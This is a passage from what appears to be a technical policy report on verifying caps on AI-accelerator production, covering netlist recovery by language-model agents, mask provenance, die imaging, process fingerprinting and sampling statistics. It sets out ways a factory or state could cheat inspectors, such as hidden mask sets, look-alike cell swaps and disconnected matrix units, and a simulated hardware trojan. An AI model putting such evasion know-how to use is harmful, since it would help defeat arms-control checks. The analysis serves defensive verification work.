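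The harder test was to train the network on variants of one small microcontroller and use it on another. The best version labelled 84% of gates correctly, but its average score across block types was 55%, so it did well on the common types and poorly on the rest. Errors of this size might be tolerable when looking for an accelerator, because matrix units make up much of its logic, but they would matter more when looking for a small block such as a link interface.

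Language models can also rewrite a netlist as readable source code. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) divides the netlist into pieces, each with all the logic that determines the next state of a group of related registers. A language model rewrites each piece, and separate software either proves that the new code behaves identically or returns an example where it doesn't. The researchers removed all names and blocked web access so that the models could not look up the designs.

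In tests on 21 combinations of model and circuit, the tool recovered compact, proven code for 17, compared with six when the model received the whole netlist at once. An earlier version recovered the largest circuit, a 20,794-gate part of Intel's 1985 80386 processor. Rearranging the gates without changing their function did not stop the tool. It could not recover the original design when the netlist contained gates of unknown function or when the circuit needed a secret key.

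*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on arithmetic. Its tool feeds chosen inputs into a circuit, fits a formula to the outputs and tries to prove that the formula is exact. In one case, a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the result but a sum of 512 contributed −512, which showed that the circuit stored the sum as a signed 10-bit number. The tool recovered exact code for all 30 circuits in a benchmark from a 2022 contest. In a separate test, it identified an exponential function in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, from a table of the outputs for every possible input.

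Nobody appears to have published a test of these tools on a complete AI accelerator. The bfloat16 function comes fairly close, as does a multiply-accumulate unit that Efe and colleagues used. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) explains that most industrial netlists are proprietary, so academics rely on small open designs that differ markedly from commercial ones. It mentions one public dataset, CircuitNet 2.0, that includes blocks from GPUs and AI chips, but that dataset is for predicting properties such as wiring congestion and signal delays. A larger dataset used in *CircuitGate* (2026) has 83,155 circuits from 1,189 open-source designs.

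Researchers could close part of this gap without any company's permission. Nvidia has published the source code of NVDLA, a small accelerator for embedded devices. *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019) notes that users can configure it to trade off speed, power and area. Researchers could generate many versions, mix them with designs for ordinary processors and measure how often a detection tool finds them.

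The other doubt is whether the analysis can scale to a chip as large as the H100. At four transistors per gate, the H100 has up to 20 billion gates, about a million times as many as the 80386 circuit. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) reports a method that can handle millions of gates, but the method only identifies the registers that hold a circuit's state.

The difference in size is less serious than it looks because the design is repetitive. Once software has found the 576 copies of the matrix unit, it needs to analyze only one, and that unit consists mostly of repeated multipliers. A 16-bit multiply-and-add circuit probably has a few thousand gates, well within the range of circuit sizes tested. Software can still fail at that size, as the tool built by Efe and colleagues did in all three attempts at a 3,375-gate encryption circuit.

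The inspector also has to count the multipliers, because finding some isn't enough to show that a die is an AI accelerator. A laptop's neural processing unit that performs 40 trillion operations a second at 1.5 GHz has about 13,000 8-bit multipliers, while GH100 can do the work of about 590,000.

In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and reading netlists and could reproduce the key results of only seven, which is a reason for caution about the whole field. They also criticise most methods for assuming an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic for one reconstructed from microscope images. This criticism mostly does not apply at tape-out, because software can extract the netlist from a complete file.

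### From the approved file to the wafer

Inspectors would register a layout's fingerprint after approving it, but the foundry still has to change the file. Suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks sometimes have the foundry insert the blocks' layouts itself, and the foundry adds dummy shapes in empty areas. According to the workshop report by CCC and SRC, foundries may also alter a layout to make it easier to manufacture, usually after consulting the designers but possibly without their knowledge. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the customer's file with the final version and register both fingerprints.

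Mask patterns are also hard to check because they don't look like the layout. Most lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to print much smaller details, so a square on the mask comes out as a blurred dot. Software compensates by bending the edges of shapes and adding thin bars that affect the light but don't print. It may also split one layer across several masks. The mask data therefore has a completely different fingerprint from the approved layout.

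Inspectors could recompute the mask data with the same software and settings and check whether the result is identical. This takes a lot of computing. Nvidia said in 2023 that the H100 needs 89 masks and that processing one of them took two weeks on ordinary processors, or eight hours with its own GPUs and software. Processing all 89 one after another would take more than three years on ordinary processors, or about a month with Nvidia's system.

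Working in the other direction takes less effort. Inspectors can take a small window of the mask data, simulate what it would print, and compare the result with the layout. If the two differ over 5% of the die, checking 100 randomly placed windows gives a 99.4% chance of finding the difference. The chance falls to about 10% if they differ over only 0.1% of the die.

The mask shop then writes the pattern onto a plate and inspects it for defects. One common method compares neighbouring copies of the die on the same mask. This doesn't work if the die fills the whole mask, as the H100's does, so the inspection machine has to compare the mask with the data file. Inspectors could use the same comparison to confirm that the mask carries the registered design, provided they control which file the machine uses.

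Each mask has a serial number that the lithography machine reads when it loads the mask, so the machine's log can show which mask exposed which batch of wafers. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes how digital signatures and fingerprints could link design files, manufacturing data and finished chips in one chain. There seems to be no published trial in which outside inspectors followed a chip through every step, so the table shows how the chain could work in principle.

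| Step | Record | How a cheat could break the link | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved layout to final layout | Fingerprints of both files | Replace a ready-made block with matrix units | Comparison of the two files |
| Final layout to mask data | Software settings | Start from a different layout | Simulation of random windows |
| Mask data to mask | Inspection images, log of the mask-writing machine | Make another mask with the same serial number | Imaging the mask again |
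| Mask to wafer | Log of the lithography machine | Load a hidden mask and record the approved number | Inspectors' own camera at the loading port, comparison of a finished die with the file |

### Hidden and altered masks

To print an accelerator instead of a phone processor, a factory has to replace nearly the whole mask set, because transistors and wires from different designs don't fit together. A set for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, which a government could afford. Writing a detailed mask takes very roughly ten hours, so a set of 80 could occupy one machine for about a month, and inspectors in the mask shop would have a good chance of noticing. But the government could have the masks made in a secret shop and carry them into the factory, since all 80 would fit in a van.

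Inspectors could not detect the hidden set of masks from the factory's own totals. In the earlier example of a factory that makes 500 accelerator wafers among 10,000 declared as phone processors, each wafer goes through about as many exposures as the declared product requires, so the records match if the managers log the phone masks' serial numbers. Inspectors need to see the masks themselves, for example with a camera that photographs each mask as the machine loads it. If they had also recorded tiny scratches or other random marks on the approved masks, a copied serial number alone would not be enough to pass off another mask as an approved one.

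A subtler method is to change only a few masks. Chip companies often correct mistakes by redoing some of the wiring layers and keeping the transistor layers. A cheat could submit a layout in which most of the matrix units are disconnected from the rest of the chip, explain them as spare circuits, and connect them later with a few new masks. Checks of randomly chosen windows might miss such a small change. The best defence is to count every matrix unit in the approved layout, whether or not it is connected.

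An additional mask would show up as an extra exposure in a wafer's history, but not in the monthly totals. If each of the 10,000 wafers needs 80 exposures, the factory performs 800,000 a month, and one extra exposure on 500 wafers adds 0.06%. Factories routinely strip and repeat faulty exposures, and these repeats could easily hide a difference that small. Inspectors would need each wafer's record and an explanation for every repeat.

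If a customer has deceived the factory, the staff have no reason to use masks that differ from the submitted layout, so checking the layout would expose most disguised accelerators before production. A complicit factory could swap the masks, so inspectors also have to check the masks in use or the finished dies.

### Contracts and trade secrets

The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in January 2025 not to rely on design files, partly because contracts may forbid foundries from analysing them and partly because a chip's performance is hard to judge from its design file.

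The parties could solve the contract problem by passing laws that either allow the inspection regardless of what a contract says or forbid foundries from accepting advanced designs unless the customer consents to inspection. The bureau writes that the files could provide "greater clarity" about a chip's use and performance, which is a good reason to pass such laws.

Uncertainty in judging performance matters mainly for borderline chips like AD102. A treaty could make this easier by fixing the assumptions, such as a standard clock speed for each manufacturing process. Some gaming chips would then count as accelerators even though their makers sell them at lower speeds, and the parties would have to accept this or handle those chips through a separate quota.

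The most serious objection is that inspection could expose trade secrets. *ASSURE* (2020) describes how a dishonest foundry employee could use the design files to work out how a chip functions and steal the design. Giving inspectors access increases the number of people who could do this, some of them from rival countries. Recognition software adds to the danger because thieves can use it too. Efe and colleagues present their software as an attack, and running it with a low-cost model typically cost less than a dollar per small circuit.

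Companies can protect a design by locking it, or adding gates that work correctly only with a secret key. The design house loads the key after manufacture, so the foundry never has everything it needs to copy the chip. Locking would give a cheat a respectable excuse for submitting a file that inspectors can't fully understand. However, the multipliers would still take up space in the layout. Inspectors could ask for the key or assume that a locked block has the highest performance its circuits allow.

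### Neutral inspectors and sealed rooms

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to verify chips from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage.

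If the level of checking depended on a product's declared importance, a cheat could get the lightest checks by declaring the accelerator as an unimportant product. To prevent this, inspectors would have to ignore the declared purpose and choose the level of checking from things they can measure, such as the manufacturing process and die area.

Neutral inspectors could work in a sealed room at the foundry, on a computer with no network connection. They would run software that the parties had agreed on beforehand, which would report only the die area, the number of multipliers, the amount of memory, the interfaces and the file's fingerprint. Twenty such numbers take up about 80 bytes, while the layout of a large chip can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The inspectors would need to look at the circuits only if the software found something it could not classify.

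This is close to the small expert team that Scher and Thiergart proposed. Baker finds some encouragement in nuclear arms control, where states accepted inspectors and their equipment near sensitive sites, and the United States and Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a competitor can copy a stolen chip design perfectly and use it, so companies may object more strongly than the armed forces did.

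Researchers have built a small-scale version of automatic file screening for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can load from a file. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes an "FPGA antivirus" that cloud companies could run on customers' files. In tests on one maker's chips, it detected all known circuits of the harmful types it targeted. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) reports preliminary results in which dedicated circuits cut the screening time from seconds to milliseconds. Customers still have to trust the cloud company with the check, just as a foundry's customers would have to trust inspectors.

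A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, could in theory replace the sealed room. The design house would send an encrypted file that only the agreed software could read. But Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, points out that current versions are not secure against physical attacks and that their guarantees depend on the processor's manufacturer. Rival governments would have trouble agreeing on a manufacturer.

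### Proofs about a hidden design

With a zero-knowledge proof, a design house could convince inspectors that a file meets a condition without showing it to them. It would work roughly like this:

1. The design house registers the fingerprint of its layout.
2. The parties agree on a program that, for example, counts the multipliers and checks whether there are fewer than 20,000.
3. The design house runs the program on the layout and produces a mathematical proof that it did so correctly on the file with that fingerprint.
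4. The inspectors check the proof. They learn that the answer is yes, and nothing else about the design.

*BlindMarket* (2026) comes closest to this for chips. It lets the buyer of a circuit block verify that the block has certain properties before the seller reveals it, with no trusted third party. It is designed to scale better than earlier methods, but only for individual blocks that a company might buy for its own chip. Nobody seems to have produced such a proof for the layout of a complete accelerator, and doing so would usually take far more computing than running the agreed program alone. That program would also have to recognise multipliers reliably, even though the designer could study it and look for a layout whose multipliers it miscounts.

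Simpler cryptography could already help with the masks. The design house would divide the approved layout into small tiles, fingerprint each one and combine the fingerprints into a single registered value. When inspectors choose a random window on a mask, the design house would reveal only the matching tile, and the inspectors would use the registered value to check that it belongs to the approved file. They could compare the mask with the layout at a hundred tiles, each 0.1 mm on a side, and see only one square millimetre of the design, or about 0.12% of an H100-sized die.

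## Examining a finished die

A complicit factory can show inspectors one set of masks and print with another, but it can't alter a die that an inspector has taken away. A laboratory can then investigate which manufacturing process produced the die, whether it matches an approved design, and how much AI arithmetic it could do, though each question needs different evidence. TechInsights, for example, could trace a compute die in a Huawei processor to TSMC, but couldn't determine from the silicon who had placed the order.

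The table lists the main methods from cheapest to most expensive. The prices are rough.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the markings | None of the silicon | Seconds | A magnifying glass | Yes |
| Ordinary X-ray | Outlines of dies, package wiring | Minutes | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Yes |
| Electrical test | Speed, not structure | Hours | A suitable board or wafer tester | Yes |
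| Infrared imaging | 1–2 micrometres (µm) | Seconds per mm² | A modified camera, or a laser microscope for about $1 million | Yes |
| Etching and electron microscopy | A few nanometres | 12–50 hours per mm² on older chips | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | No |
| Laboratory X-ray tomography | 75–80 nanometres | 10 hours for 1,200 µm³ | A specialised microscope | No, the laboratory thins it |
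| Synchrotron X-ray tomography | 4 nanometres | 40 hours for a piece under 5 µm wide | A particle accelerator the size of a large building | No, the laboratory cuts a piece out |

### Markings, X-rays and electrical tests

Package markings are weak evidence of the chip inside. Andrew Huang's *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a survey of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity. Removing the plastic with acid exposed a wide variety of chips, some apparently from unauthorised production runs.

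An ordinary X-ray machine can image the inside of a package without opening it. Silicon is nearly transparent to these X-rays, so the image shows the size of a die and the position of its wires but almost nothing about its transistors. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor that used X-ray tomography, which combines images from many angles, to measure the memory dies stacked above the processor. Their dimensions were consistent with a known process of the Chinese memory maker CXMT. An inspector could use the same method to count the memory stacks in a package, and a chip declared as a phone processor would fail inspection if it had six stacks of HBM beside it.

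For an electrical test, an inspector mounts the chip on a board, runs large matrix multiplications and times them. A fast result proves that the chip has the circuits to produce it, but a slow result doesn't prove that the chip lacks them. Nvidia's limits on the RTX 5090, for example, would hide much of what its die can do. A complicit factory could go further and supply firmware that leaves most of the matrix units off until someone enters a code.

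Nearly every chip also has a scan chain, a test path that links its registers so that the factory can load patterns of bits and read out the results. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on Huang's blog bunniestudios, explains that inspectors shouldn't rely on the scan chain alone because a dishonest designer can add circuits that recognise the test and return the expected answers. The test patterns are also usually secret, and makers often disable the scan chain before selling the chip.

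### Infrared light through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. An inspector can therefore light a die from the back, where no wiring blocks the view, and photograph the reflections from the metal closest to the transistors. Huang did this with 1,070-nanometre lamps and ordinary digital cameras without their infrared filters.

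Each pixel in these pictures covers 1.1 to 1.9 µm. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 µm tall, so the gates blur together, but memory blocks, interfaces and processor cores are easy to pick out. Huang later built a machine that scans a whole chip automatically, taking seconds per square millimetre. If each square millimetre took five seconds, an H100-sized die would take a little over an hour.

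An accelerator's main parts are very large on this scale. The H100's die has 144 processor blocks. If they fill half the die, each covers nearly 3 mm², or more than a million pixels at 1.5 µm per pixel.

Inspectors can also estimate how much memory a die contains. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) analyses laser microscope images of a 22-nanometre chip. The memory cells are too small to see, but the circuits that read each group of columns are wide enough to count. The number of rows has to come from other evidence, in this case the chip's published source code. Someone who controls the factory might be able to hide an extra row, which would matter for a security chip but not for a cap on accelerators.

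The method works only if the back of the die is exposed, as it already is in many processor packages. A die straight from the wafer has no package, but its back may need polishing. Grinding marks noticeably blurred the 22-nanometre pictures in bunniestudios' earlier comparison.

Huang's other reservation is that nobody outside the company knows what the picture of a closed design should look like. A treaty body that had approved the layout would know, and could compare each die with a picture calculated from the layout file or with a reference die that a laboratory had already studied in detail. Companies might also object less to infrared than to stronger methods, since a picture that can't resolve gates is of limited use for copying the chip.

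### Comparing a chip with its design file

A laboratory normally has to destroy a chip to see its individual gates. Electrons don't travel far into solid material, so a scanning electron microscope can image only the surface.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative public test of whether such images can prove that a chip matches its design file. The test used chips that one of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed during his doctorate and had manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The rest of the team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

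There were ten changes per chip. In four places, the chip had a working logic cell where the altered file listed filler, which takes up space but computes nothing. In the other six, the file named a different logic cell from the one on the chip. (A cell is a ready-made gate or small circuit from a library, and a design uses each type thousands of times.)

The team milled each chip from the back, etched away the remaining silicon and took several thousand electron-microscope images. Software stitched the images together, aligned them with the design file and cropped out each cell. Where the file listed filler cells, it searched for vias, the bright dots where metal connects to the transistors. Elsewhere, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

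| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the design | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Software time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

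Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, one hair can cover a whole row. The false alarms are a minor problem, because a person could probably check them all by eye in a day or two.

The three misses, all at 28 nanometres, could have come from poor images or from cells that look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images to find out. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to locate its vias precisely, then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted another type better than the one in the file. This method found every change on all four chips and reduced false alarms on all but the 65-nanometre chip.

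But Dorschel and colleagues also found pairs of cells that no amount of averaging could distinguish. At 28 nanometres, five pairs with different functions had identical via patterns. Most of the closest matches were opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. In a simulated design, they swapped two such cells in a small processor and disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory, a change the imaging method would not have detected.

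That is alarming for anyone buying a security chip, but it matters much less for a production cap. The 40 changes in the original test affected about 0.001% of the cells, while an accelerator differs from a phone processor almost everywhere. Imaging a patch 0.1 mm on a side, which contains about 15,000 cells at 28 nanometres, would take about 22 minutes of microscope time, plus preparation. If the factory had used a different mask set, a patch of that size would very likely reveal it.

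A cheat might still exploit look-alike cells if the approved layout included a large block of matrix units that one inverter keeps switched off. The factory could print a buffer in place of the inverter, which would switch the units on. Changing a transistor's doping, the impurities that control how it conducts, can also alter a circuit without changing its shape. Huang notes that infrared, electron microscopy and high-resolution X-rays would all normally miss this. Special electron-microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly over a whole die. The defence is to count matrix units even if they appear to be switched off, just as with disconnected units in a layout file.

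Even a perfect match only proves that the chip agrees with the file. Someone still has to establish what the file describes.

### Chips at 7 nanometres and below

Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this one for a chip at 7 nanometres or below, the range in which the accelerators are made. Microscopes have enough resolution for it, since Ahmad and Wagner measured individual fins in 7-nanometre-class chips. But their slices showed areas only a few hundred nanometres wide, and the difficulty is covering enough of the die.

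A rough calculation gives an idea of the effort. Logic cells in TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, are 240 nanometres tall, compared with about 800 at 28 nanometres. To show them equally well, a microscope needs about 11 times as many pixels per square millimetre. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, that is more than 400 hours per square millimetre:

- a patch 0.1 mm on a side takes about four hours;
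- one 3 mm² processor block takes about 50 days;
- a whole H100-sized die takes nearly 40 years.

Several microscopes could share the work, and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum mention models built specifically for imaging chips. Instead of imaging the whole die with an electron microscope, inspectors could find the repeated blocks in an infrared picture, then use electron microscopy on one matrix unit and a few random patches. The number of look-alike cells could grow as cells shrink. The average pair of cells was clearly more similar at 28 nanometres than at the three older sizes, though four libraries are too few to establish a trend.

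X-ray tomography could in principle show the transistors and all the wiring above them without stripping the chip layer by layer. Commercial laboratory machines resolve only 300 nanometres to 1 µm. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan at the US standards institute NIST that resolved 75 to 80 nanometres. The team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. They think two hours would have been enough for similar quality. But they had to thin the chip to a few micrometres first, and the features on a current accelerator are several times smaller than the scan could resolve.

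The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce extremely bright X-rays. In 2024 a Swiss-led team imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. They used ptychography, in which the sample moves through the beam in overlapping steps and a computer reconstructs its structure from the scattered X-rays. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the sample was less than 5 µm across, and the researchers cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Physics World reported that in an earlier experiment with an 11 µm pillar, the damage came from preparing the sample rather than from the X-rays.

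Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut this to one hour. One instrument would then need more than 4,000 years, instead of about 190,000, to image an H100-sized die in pieces of that size.

The same institute has a variant for flat samples that doesn't require cutting out a pillar. It reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a 16-nanometre chip, and imaging a region 40 µm across took about two days. Anthony Levi, a co-author of the 4-nanometre work, says in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that there is "no real barrier" to offering chip imaging as a service after a few upgrades. But a year later, his own team wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using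 Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods still lack the throughput for large-scale inspection. For now, a synchrotron looks most useful for settling a dispute about one small part of a die.

### How dimensions identify a process

The transistors on an advanced logic die typically have fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current, and gates that cross the fins and switch the current on and off. The foundry's process largely fixes the spacing of both. A design house chooses where to put its circuits but can't choose a different fin spacing, so measuring these spacings can help identify the process that made the die.

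Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's newest process, N+3, with TSMC's N6 by cutting thin slices through one phone processor from each.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin spacing (nm) | 30–32 | 34 |
| Gate spacing (nm) | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a logic cell (nm) | 228 | 240 |
| Height of a fin relative to its width | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Position of the gate contact | Above the active part of the transistor | Beside it |

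The gate spacing is identical, so a laboratory that measured nothing else could confuse the two. The position of the gate contact is a better clue because it reflects a choice about how to build the transistor. Differences of a nanometre or two need some caution. Ahmad and Wagner found a fin spacing of 34 nanometres on N6, although sources usually list 33 for the closely related N7. Ahmad and Wagner also describe their figures for fin shape as approximate.

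The method has already worked without the manufacturer's help. SMIC had published no roadmap that named the process used for the Kirin 9030, and observers' guesses ranged from a 5-nanometre process to an improved version of N+2, the previous process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3 from the chip's structure and dimensions. A later study, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, extends the measurements to every wiring level and reconstructs the complete set of masks.

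Every copy of a cell has its vias in the same places, so a laboratory that has catalogued a foundry's cells can recognise them on an unknown die. This is weaker evidence than fin spacing, because design houses can also get cell libraries from other suppliers.

Pictures of the floor plan are a poor substitute for these measurements. An early Tom's Hardware article on Huawei's Ascend 910B repeated the belief that SMIC had made the compute die, and described the die's large size as consistent with SMIC's less dense process. TechInsights' teardown contradicted this.

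A fingerprint identifies the process used to make a die, but not the building or date it was made. Two plants that run the same process for the same company would be very hard to tell apart. Under a production cap, an inspector who takes a die from a declared factory already knows where it came from. The fingerprint is more useful when accelerators are found in an undeclared data centre, because it narrows the search to the few factories that could have made them.

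### Reading a floor plan

In a die image, memory appears as smooth, regular rectangles, while ordinary logic has an irregular texture. Processor cores and matrix units repeat, often in rows or mirrored pairs, and interfaces to memory or other dies usually run along the edges. With some experience, and preferably an image of an earlier chip from the same company, an analyst can label most of the large blocks.

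Ahmad and Wagner examined die images of the Kirin 9030 and its predecessor. The two dies have almost the same area, but the newer one has six graphics units instead of four and three AI cores instead of two. They could measure how much each block had shrunk, but had to infer from speed tests whether Huawei had redesigned the smallest processor cores, because the image didn't show this.

Counting matrix units has the same limit. The compute die of Huawei's original Ascend 910 has 32 AI cores and the 910B's seems to have 25, but the 910B's cores are a newer type, so an inspector can't tell from the counts which die is faster. As with Nvidia's AD102 and GH100 dies, the inspector has to examine one unit closely enough to count its multipliers.

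Inspectors could clear a small die against the main US threshold, a TPP of 4,800, by measuring its area. The H100 delivers a TPP of 19.4 per square millimetre. If the Kirin 9030's 140 mm² die had the same density, its TPP would be about 2,700. Its actual TPP must be much lower, because SMIC's process is less advanced than the one Nvidia uses and a phone processor needs most of its area for other functions. A lower threshold would call for a closer examination.

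### Hard cases

Chip makers switch off parts of a die with fuses, tiny elements that they change permanently after manufacture. A disabled block remains in the silicon and looks the same as the working blocks around it. An image of an RTX 5090's die would therefore show all 192 processor blocks, while an electrical test would detect only 170. Both counts are correct, but a production cap should use the higher one. An inspector would struggle to prove that a block is permanently disabled, because the fuse may be too small to find without the design file and the maker may have built in a way to override it.

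No method in the table can distinguish a gaming die from an AI die if the two are physically identical, as with the GB202, which is used in both the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. Fuse settings can show which product Nvidia chose for a particular die, but they are still blank on a wafer that has just left the production line.

Reconfigurable chips, or FPGAs, are different because the die doesn't contain the final circuit. Images show a grid of general-purpose logic, blocks of memory and, on most larger models, rows of ready-made multipliers. The user's circuit is usually stored in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Inspectors can't tell from the die whether an FPGA will process radio signals or run a neural network, but they can count the multipliers and calculate the most AI arithmetic it could do. Some FPGAs include dedicated matrix units and HBM interfaces, which inspectors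 should treat as they would on any other chip.

Huawei's Ascend 610 is an example of a die with no clear purpose. The chip did not officially exist when photographs of it appeared. According to Tom's Hardware, it has 16 general-purpose cores, an interface for laptop-type memory and eight large AI cores of the kind used in the original Ascend 910. It might be for cars, robots or small servers, but an inspector can estimate its TPP without knowing which. The Ascend 910 reaches a TPP of 4,096 with 32 such cores, so eight of them at the same speed would reach about 1,000.

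An unfamiliar chiplet allows the same approach, but if it has interfaces to other dies, the inspector needs to see those dies too.

### Claims about the product and claims about its use

| What a factory might state | What examining a die can establish |
|---|---|
| "We made it on our 7-nanometre process." | Confirms or refutes the process, but not which plant ran it |
| "It is the design you approved." | Refutes a swapped design easily; a confirmation leaves room for look-alike cells and changes in doping |
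| "It is a phone processor." | Refutes the label if the die has large arrays of matrix units or HBM interfaces |
| "It can't use HBM." | Confirms this if the die has no HBM interface and no link to a die that might have one |
| "Its TPP is 1,500." | Gives the highest plausible figure, but not the speed at which the owner will run it |
| "We have permanently disabled half of it." | Shows that the disabled half exists, but rarely that it can never work again |
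| "The customer is a camera company." | Nothing, unless the circuits match another company's known design |
| "Gamers will buy it." | Nothing |

Refuting a die's label is generally easier than confirming it. A single HBM interface is enough to discredit the description "phone processor", but a camera chip with a modest number of matrix units could end up in a camera, a car or a rack of servers with no change to its transistors.

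Examining a new die can't reveal its buyer, price, destination or future software. The parties can check claims about these only through records, customer visits and tracking, or they can make the claims irrelevant by counting dies by capability.

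## Sampling chips and checking them against wafer counts

A laboratory can learn a lot about one die, but a factory that processes 10,000 wafers of phone processors a month makes over six million dies. Inspectors can examine only a few of them, and how much they can infer about the rest depends on where they take the sample and how they choose it. Inspectors can also count the dies, because the factory has to ship, store or scrap every one it prints.

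### Where to take the samples

On the production line, inspectors can choose from everything the declared factory makes, including dies that the managers plan to divert. If a wafer spends three months in the factory, inspectors who come once a month have about three chances to pick it. But the managers could move a suspicious batch to another room when the inspectors reach the gate.

Nuclear inspectors use a method that would help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material, can have a plant's operator file records in a secure electronic mailbox, for example daily, and then inspect at short notice. A chip factory could file the batch number, product and mask set of every batch before anyone knows which batches the inspectors will choose. The managers would then have to explain any listed batch that was missing and any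 unlisted batch on the line. Baker suggests a related rule that data centres and storage sites keep each chip for a minimum time so that inspectors can ask to see it.

Inspectors at the declared packaging house can see the finished product, but their samples would miss any dies sent to a secret packaging line. The packaging house is more useful for matching arriving dies against the factory's shipments, much as the IAEA compares what one nuclear site reports shipping with what the next site measures on arrival.

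Inspectors can also buy phones in shops and take out the processors. This confirms that the declared product exists and matches its approved design, but the buyer of diverted chips may never sell them openly. If all the false chips go to a government data centre, inspectors won't find any in shops, however many phones they buy.

In the Huawei case, one of the banned processors was enough to show that something had gone wrong, but this evidence emerged only after TSMC had already delivered the dies.

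Some proposals would continue sampling after the sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the locations and owners of random AI chips, from manufacture to destruction, to find undeclared computing clusters. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose picking exported chips by serial number and asking their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They rate this as highly effective, but rate tracing random chips through shipping papers lower because companies can forge documents.

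Both proposals start from a list of known AI chips, and a disguised accelerator isn't on it. Inspectors could adapt the return request by choosing a batch of supposed phone processors from the factory's records and asking the customer for a few of them. A customer who had received accelerators would need to find phone processors with the right serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners might swap serial numbers or send replicas, so a laboratory would have to examine the returned chips. Inspectors would also have to reach the customer before the customer had built the processors into phones and sold them.

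### How many samples to take

Suppose a share p of the items is false and inspectors pick n of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being honest, so the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of catching at least one false item is therefore:

Detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of false items | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 90% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
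|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 149 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 460 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The number of samples inspectors need hardly depends on the factory's output, as long as that output is far larger than the sample. It depends heavily on the share of false items, which differs between wafers and dies. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 wafers carry accelerators, so 5% of the wafers are false and a sample of 59 wafers is enough. But a wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 mm² or about 63 accelerators of 814 mm², so accelerators make up only about 0.5% of the dies. Inspectors who picked dies from a mixed bin would need to sample about 580.

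Dies that differ this much in size are easy to tell apart by eye, so a camera could check every wafer without sampling. Random sampling is mainly useful against a careful cheat, who would divide the accelerator into chiplets the size of a phone processor.

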